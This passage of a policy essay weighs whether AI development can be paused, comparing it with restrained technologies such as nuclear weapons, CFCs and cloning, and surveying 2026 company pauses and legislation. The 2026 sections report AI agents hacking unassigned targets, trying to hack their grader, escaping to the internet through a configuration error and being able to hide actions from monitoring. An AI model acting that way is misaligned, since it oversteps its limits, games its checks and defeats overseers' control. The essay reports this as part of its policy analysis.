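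A pause could be most useful as a signal. At a 10 per cent risk, China should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 38 per cent chance that the United States will do the same. If a visible American pause raised China's estimate from 30 to 40 per cent, restraint would become its best choice. Lifland's proposal for an early American pause fits this reasoning. The pause would be persuasive only if it were expensive and easy to observe, since developers could reverse a promise overnight. It would also work only on a government that takes the danger seriously. If China put the risk at 2 per cent, no American pause would make restraint its best reply in a single round, and American diplomats would do better to begin with the evidence for the danger.

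## Other technologies that were held back

Competition does not defeat every limit on technology. Rival states or firms have given up a useful technology in quite a few cases while the rest of industry carried on, although many of these cases are weaker evidence than they look.

### Maas's survey

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled one of the longest lists of technologies that were held back. He describes a sample in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, and in online comments he put the full list at about 160 candidates. It includes technologies that arrived late, that people decided not to pursue, or that they built and then abandoned. Some parties held back on their own, some by agreement with others, and some under outside pressure. Maas rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it carries over to advanced AI, but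 he calls these ratings subjective and says many cases need much more analysis.

Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Technologies can also be delayed without such a decision. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed that such an easy improvement was possible. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This suggests that legal doubt alone can deter investors. Neither case shows whether governments can stop a technology their rivals understand and want.

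The abandoned projects are more relevant. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended its Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year AI project meant to develop "machines that think", and moved the money to more applied computing. Other people later built much of what DARPA had wanted, so one funder's decision to stop may only delay a technology.

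Maas says that many people at the time thought the technologies on his list were inevitable. He thinks we make the same mistake in retrospect, because we remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. We may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. When states agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, for example, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that their production and spread had appeared imminent. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that interest in them now appears low, although developers have made other weapons that dazzle people.

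### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If nine of these produced today's arsenals, more than 70 per cent did not. South Africa went furthest before turning back, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990.

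Any government with a dangerous neighbour had something to gain from nuclear weapons. For many, an alliance was a partial substitute. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with American nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also promised its members access to civilian nuclear technology, so they could still use nuclear power if they gave up the bomb.

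A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make without a large and specialised plant. Sandberg says governments failed to protect the general "nuclear secrets" but could still restrict access to materials, processes and key components. He thinks this system of restrictions has depended more on political pressure than on law. He also considers it lucky that nuclear weapons require rare substances and expensive facilities with no other use. The data centres used for AI have many other uses.

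The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

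The Baruch Plan, an earlier and more ambitious proposal that the United States presented in 1946, failed completely. It would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that AI researchers draw from this episode. Some are encouraged that great powers seriously discussed such a radical idea. Others conclude that rivals will never see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The draft AI treaty has a milder version of this problem, because it would freeze an American lead of several months, which is a much smaller advantage than being the only country with the bomb.

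### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The United States gave up relatively little, because germs act slowly and unpredictably and it already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would have been most useful to weaker states.

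The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Breaches are hard to detect because much of the equipment for growing dangerous germs is also used to make vaccines and other medicines. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and signed it, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

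In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The clearest evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union, which had the largest such programme, had therefore broken the ban on biological weapons for most of the ban's first two decades. Other countries learned the details mainly from people who had worked in the programme.

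The ban has still had some effect. More than fifty years later, no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo reduces their spread, at least for now, but warns that the risk may be growing. By comparison, he considers the ban on chemical weapons fairly well enforced, though some states have acquired and used them.

A ban like the one on biological weapons would be inadequate for superintelligence. The world survived the largest known violation of that ban because the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. But many advocates of limits on AI fear that a secret superintelligence could cause a catastrophe even if its owner never meant to use it as a weapon.

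### CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

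The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

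CFC makers had the most to lose from regulation. The largest, the American company DuPont, resisted it for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell the replacements. Public pressure may have helped too. The essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the chance of the early national bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, although its author spent only a few hours on each case.

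Violations of the CFC ban are unusually easy to detect because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists measure them around the world. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. AI training runs leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so they can't be monitored this way.

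The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest case against the inseparability claim. Engineers found other chemicals that could keep food cold, although in 1980 someone could have argued that CFCs were here to stay because cities needed refrigerated food and refrigerators needed CFCs. However, people had used CFCs for half a century before they agreed to stop, and the damage was slow enough for the ozone layer to recover, whereas an AI catastrophe might not allow that much time.

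### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human beings, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States has no specific federal ban. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. Almost thirty years after Dolly, no one has confirmed a case of human cloning.

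Sandberg's explanation for the lack of human cloning is that hardly anyone wants a cloned baby. People who cannot have children in the usual way have other options, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Any doctor who tried to clone a baby would risk a miscarriage, a sick child and a ruined career. A small clinic might hide the work, but a genetic test could later reveal that the child was a clone.

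Firms and governments want AI very much, so we can learn little about limiting it from technologies that were held back mainly because few people wanted them. Gene editing is a more useful comparison because many more parents might want it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but their disapproval had not stopped him from editing the embryos.

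### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The story that Japan gave up guns is the most striking in the literature on restraint, but also the least reliable. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese then all but abandoned them for more than 200 years after 1637. He suggested that the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Maas's essay lists the case as a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers.

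Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. One article of a 1588 decree ordered peasants to surrender all their weapons, including guns, but the next mentioned only swords. Officials mainly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords, which were a sign of rank. Peasants kept many guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000, while the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

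Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people thought of guns as farm tools for scaring off or killing animals that damaged crops. Even Perrin may not have been describing a formal ban, since Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised his book as the story of a weapon that disappeared without ever being "officially proscribed".

Japan stopped using guns on a large scale mainly because its large wars ended. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) objected as soon as the book appeared that the example of a peaceful, feudal and closed country did not prove that people can control technology. *Putting the genie back in the barrel*, a series of blog posts, quotes a historian's simpler explanation that once the regional lords could not obtain guns, the shoguns had no need to make them either. On this account, control of supply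 ended an arms race among the lords, much as advocates of AI limits hope that control of chips could end one between states. But the lords had a common ruler and no serious foreign enemy. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers rushed to buy modern weapons, as Kaczynski's theory of competition would predict.

### How AI compares

The table sets frontier AI beside the four limits that really existed.

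| Technology | Who stood to gain | How visible a breach is | Substitute | How long the limit has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States with armed rivals | Usually visible, because of large plants | Alliances | Since 1970, with several failures |
| Biological weapons | Mostly weaker states | Hard to see | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975, with a huge secret breach |
| CFCs | Chemical firms and their customers | Measurable in the air | Other chemicals | Since 1989, with smaller breaches |
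| Human cloning | Very few people | Hard to see before a birth | Other fertility treatments | Since the late 1990s |
| Frontier AI | Firms, armed forces and most industries | Visible for large training runs, hard to see for small ones | Existing and specialised AI | No lasting international limit yet |

Sandberg examines a wider set of bans and finds that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply, secretly and on a small scale, when the rewards are large, or when many parties are involved. He concludes that "None of the bans have been watertight".

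Frontier AI has features from both lists. Training needs large data centres, but the rewards are enormous and a finished model is easy to copy. The nearest precedent for controlling the copies is the American government's attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, which largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to move.

Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and business more than they affect the technologies. Drug laws have not stopped people from taking drugs, but they have drastically reduced scientific research into drug use. Criminals already accept the risk of breaking the law, while most researchers work openly and need funding, and companies avoid legal trouble. This favors a limit on AI as long as only large, lawful companies can train the most dangerous models. Once a small group can train them in secret, the law will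 do much less to deter the people who matter.

### Was it restraint or poor economics?

Some technologies on Maas's list may have failed because they were not good enough. Electric cars are the usual example. Maas says they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics reply that the batteries were too weak. By one measure, the energy a battery of a given size can store rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so the batteries of 1900 must have been a severe handicap. The critics are probably right about the main cause, in which case electric cars are not an example of restraint.

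Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate. He says people dropped some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too costly or redundant. In a few other cases, he sees genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. CFCs clearly belong in the second group, since they worked very well.

A technology can also be uneconomical because it was restrained. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies, describes how this happened to nuclear power. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Someone who looks only at today's prices might think that the market alone had rejected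 nuclear power. According to the same summary, it is very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development in this way, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems without deploying many of them.

### Counting successes and failures

Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his findings don't show how often restraint works. For that, we would also need to know how often people tried it. 160 successes would be a rate of 80 per cent if there were 200 attempts, but 1 per cent if there were 16,000. Nobody has counted the attempts, and failures are common. Canada banned margarine for decades, largely to please dairy farmers. The American music and film industries backed bills to outlaw gramophones and video recorders. File sharing survived years of prosecutions around the world.

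Maas points to a bias in the other direction. His list contains only cases with public records, so it misses ideas that were dropped quietly. Governments and firms must have dropped many that nobody wrote down or that historians now dismiss as unworkable. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

A stricter definition would make the evidence more useful. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks only for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The flying shuttle doesn't meet this definition, and the electric car probably doesn't either. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. CFCs are on a longer list of plausible cases the group has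 not yet studied.

Despite this selection problem, one well-documented success is enough to disprove the claim that no technology can ever be held back. But the problem does keep us from estimating the odds of holding back AI, even with 160 successes.

### The size of the prize

Supporters of a halt admit that AI is harder to give up than most of these technologies. Barnett and Scher say there are no perfect precedents, because past cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to armies and businesses before progress must stop.

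AI Impacts investigated its cases partly to find more valuable technologies that had been held back. Geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Deliberate infection trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first such trial only after several vaccines had been approved.

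However, these benefits would have been spread across the whole world, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. A company could not have charged everyone who benefited from a cooler planet, whereas AI companies can charge their customers. Germany is a better test because its government took away a large private profit. In 2010 it extended the working lives of the country's nuclear plants, which *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. The government reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan the following year, and some of the companies sued for billions. The last plants closed in 2023. But Germany had other sources of electricity, and investors expect far more than €73 billion from AI.

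Partly limiting AI might also achieve less than partly limiting earlier technologies. AI Impacts notes that the risk from most past technologies grew with the amount that people built. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as worrying as one, so preventing half of them removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, preventing half of the systems would not halve the danger.

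Maas does not claim to have answered this objection. In his view, governments and firms found it easier to hold back a technology on their own when it needed long, uncertain development with no profits along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. He still sees practical lessons in the smaller cases, because treaties were only one cause of restraint. Officials could, for example, try to redirect investment in computer hardware. Maas suggests that early funding and attention for a different approach to AI may have delayed neural networks, which now dominate the field, by decades.

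### A general-purpose technology

CFCs and nuclear weapons show that one technology can be held back without dismantling the rest. Governments phased out CFCs worldwide even though they were profitable, and most states that considered building nuclear weapons do not have them. Their factories, hospitals and power grids kept running. Both cases are hard to reconcile with strict technological determinism.

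Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues more narrowly in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies as broadly useful as AI spread by default. None of the limits in the table is a counterexample. Nuclear weapons have essentially one use, and CFCs had a handful, nearly all of which had substitutes. No past case combines wide usefulness, high profits for the technology's owners, and a product that anyone can copy.

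Still, a training ban would target scarce equipment, as nuclear controls do, rather than AI as a whole. That might work for some time, but the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year, unlike the material needed for a bomb. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who supports efforts to make restraint possible, doubts that governments could keep a strict limit in place for decades. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he points to the number of actors who might build dangerous AI, the chance that new leaders will pull their countries out, and the difficulty of verifying limits on research into algorithms. He thinks even a temporary limit could make a significant difference if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

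## What AI firms and governments have given up so far

Even a temporary limit on AI would reduce companies' revenue and might deprive governments of a military advantage. Company leaders and politicians can call for restraint without losing anything, so their actions are better evidence than their statements of whether they would accept a limit. In 2026 AI companies delayed training and held back finished models, and one lost government contracts, while governments gave up almost nothing.

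### OpenAI's pauses

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed failures to contain its AI. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the program that graded them. On 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training, a model practises tasks and an automated scorer rewards its successes. The pause covered only training that prepared the latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

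The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and covered training and internal use of the most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Customers seem to have kept access to released models.

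OpenAI also kept some agents working inside the company, where teams of them tried to escape from its research systems so that it could find weaknesses. They found several ways to reach the live internet. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

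OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart, and resumed training on 1 October after repairing these flaws and blocking internet access. Three weeks later, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

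OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause hurt its competitive position. It may have given up more by shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

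Developers can still use a model they withhold from the public, however, including to help build the next one. Withholding a model may therefore do little to slow the development of more advanced AI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

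### Anthropic's delays and its dropped pledge

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of its limits and faced consequences for keeping another. On 24 February it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Kaczynski would have predicted that the company would stop promising a pause that could put it behind.

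Three days later, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts. The company had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay hostile to the whole industry, says that OpenAI and xAI quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not. If so, Anthropic lost the business without preventing the uses it objected to.

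In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave selected firms time to prepare their defences. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. The pause did not cover its other training.

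Amodei revealed on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This was the company's longest delay, and no incident prompted it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which means making sure the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

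Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow longer. A 14-day wait has little effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's extra help. But the wait applies to the process that many advocates of limits fear most, in which AI helps to build its successors.

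Both steps are voluntary, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause. It also has new shareholders to satisfy, since it went public less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition increases the danger, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to every company would help preserve its lead.

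Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. In September, Anthropic promised to give a team of them the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks both companies are giving less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have much effect, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

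### What governments have agreed to

Most of the measures governments adopted in 2026 are rules on conduct. They govern how developers test models, protect them and report accidents, but don't restrict how capable the models can be. A limit on capability would forbid some models no matter how carefully a company built them.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had already refused to slow AI down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay by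 saying that "whoever wins AI wins". One of Trump's executive orders also rules out compulsory licences for new models.

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require anyone to limit AI development.

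The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports. Amodei had called for cooperation but also supported tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks the American lead makes a slowdown safe. To Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to stay behind, and it gives China little of the confidence that an assurance game requires.

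The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These measures could be expensive for an American company, but it could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

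American states have mainly required transparency. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but the developers write the rules and may change them. Dispatches reports that the campaign group PauseAI US wants the state's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI ignored its own rules when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

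Amodei wants a federal law based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators) concern conduct. The other two are speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing frontier development in general. These two would limit how fast capabilities grow without capping them. He would let states set stricter rules in most areas.

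### The bills that would limit capability

Two bills in Congress would go much further. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States. It would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Developers could still use the data centres they already have, so progress would slow but not stop at once. Moderate Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours.

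Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The bill would regulate models instead of buildings. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. The pause has no fixed end, so a slow or hostile administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

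Afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need permission to develop these systems and approval to release them. The department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have its owner disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it were not better than people at most tasks.

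The House and Senate versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

Local voters have been more willing to act. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. If a town keeps a data centre out, the company may build it somewhere else.

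The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that pausing alone would leave the United States exposed to attack. Chinese hackers have already used a program built on a freely available model against Taiwanese government websites, and no treaty can take such models back. The superintelligence bill would leave released models in use, so American companies would keep the defences they have today, but they would fall behind if attackers elsewhere kept getting better models.

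### What employees and the public want

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The Free Beacon says thousands signed, while Decrypt counted just over 1,300. Much like the proposed Off Switch, the letter leaves the decision to use these tools for later. The signatories work for companies that would lose money from a slowdown, which makes their request more persuasive than the same request from outsiders.

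In his September essay, Amodei says he would use the extra time to study how AI models act independently and deceive people. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not do either to any significant extent, so researchers had almost nothing to study. Today's models can do both, and he believes one or two more years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also thinks the matter is urgent, because within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet.

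Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, so Anthropic alone would need many more delays to gain the time Amodei wants. He hopes to gain it through agreement among companies, but warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government help. Competition law, for example, restricts what rival firms can agree to.

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress. The Pew Research Center, the polling firm Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked US adults about AI in 2025, before the incidents described above.

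| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop AI faster |
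| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | When should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |

The majorities in the second and third surveys are too large to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error for 2,000 people is only about two percentage points. The wording of the questions matters more. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64 per cent combines people who want a delay with people who never want superhuman AI at all. Neither survey's question mentions that China might go ahead or that a slowdown could hurt people's savings. Pew measured people's feelings about AI, which may not reflect the laws they would support.

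### The dispute over an anti-AI coalition

People who fear extinction could join forces with workers who fear for their jobs and residents who don't want a data centre nearby. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, warns them against it. He works on international AI policy, and he wrote the essay a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre bill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

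1. A pause appeals to the left and right flanks of American politics, but not to the moderates whose votes a law needs.
2. It could pass only with support from groups that have other complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or the power of large companies.
3. Those groups have more voters and lobbyists than people who fear a catastrophe, so they would settle the details.
4. The most important detail, an enforceable treaty, is also the hardest. Politicians facing an election would pass a national moratorium and leave the treaty for later.
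5. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no influence.

Leicht therefore thinks the pause most likely to pass would be worse than none. He also believes present conditions are unusually good and a pause would put them at risk. Several private companies lead the field, so neither a government nor a monopoly controls it. Democracies control most of the supply chain. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which makes its developers easy to find. He would begin with rules on transparency and reporting, then build up independent audits, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems the audits revealed.

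Leicht's critics reply that researchers would use a pause to make AI safer, so there is no reason to expect worse conditions afterwards. They see competition between several companies as part of the danger. They expect American security officials to oppose a one-sided pause, and the president either to veto it or to negotiate an international one. They also think that opposition to AI will grow whatever safety advocates do, so advocates would do better to join the movement and steer it. Finally, they ask what Leicht would do if his audits showed that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable, which his plan does not clearly cover.

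Leicht has since conceded that his essay did not fully explain why conditions would be worse after a pause. He still expects that investment would collapse and developers would look for methods harder to monitor. He also finds his critics' scenario too convenient, because it would require security officials strong enough to delay a pause until there was a treaty, but not strong enough to block the pause altogether.

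Later events support parts of both arguments. In the November votes, communities restricted data centres for reasons that had little to do with fear of catastrophe, as Leicht would have expected. But the superintelligence bill sets a threshold for training and calls for international agreements, so people who fear a catastrophe influenced its details.

Leicht had also written that no moderates were offering a milder version of a pause. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits on AI, and OpenAI wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The summer's incidents may have influenced them more than Sanders did. Still, cautious senators can now support a milder version proposed by the industry.

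### How far competition explains the short pauses

The pauses of known length lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and each company stopped only part of its work. Competition would explain these limits. If American companies are only a few months apart, a company could recover from a pause of a few weeks but would probably lose its place if it stopped for half a year. Anthropic states this reasoning explicitly in its revised policy. Governments have not removed this competitive pressure, because none of the measures in force would make a company's rivals stop too.

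The order of events suggests that incidents are also making companies more cautious. In August, OpenAI announced a pause after its agents attacked another company. In September, it stopped more of its work after a less serious incident, in which a model gained limited access to the internet. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a new model without any incident, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause.

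This record covers only two companies over a few months. OpenAI's second pause was shorter than its first, but it might have lasted about 11 days even without competition, because OpenAI stopped to repair particular faults and restarted once it believed it had repaired them. The short pauses alone therefore don't show that no company would accept a longer one.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Incidents make companies more willing to stop, while competition limits how long any of them can stop alone. In that case, further incidents would lead to more pauses but not much longer ones, unless companies stopped together or a government forced them to stop. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's call to slow down, but the accord that several of the leading companies signed 17 days later does not commit anyone to a pause.

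These pauses were also weak signals to rivals, because outsiders know about them mainly from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic's announcement came after its delay had begun. Embedded evaluators could confirm a pause to other American companies but would do little to reassure China.

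## Whether industrial society could be dismantled for good

Kaczynski would have expected reform to achieve nothing better than the short pauses of 2026. He thought overthrowing the whole technological system would be easier than permanently restraining any one part of it, and that industry, once lost, would not return for centuries. If he was right, dismantling the system could succeed where limits on AI fail.

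### Why a revolution might be easier than reform

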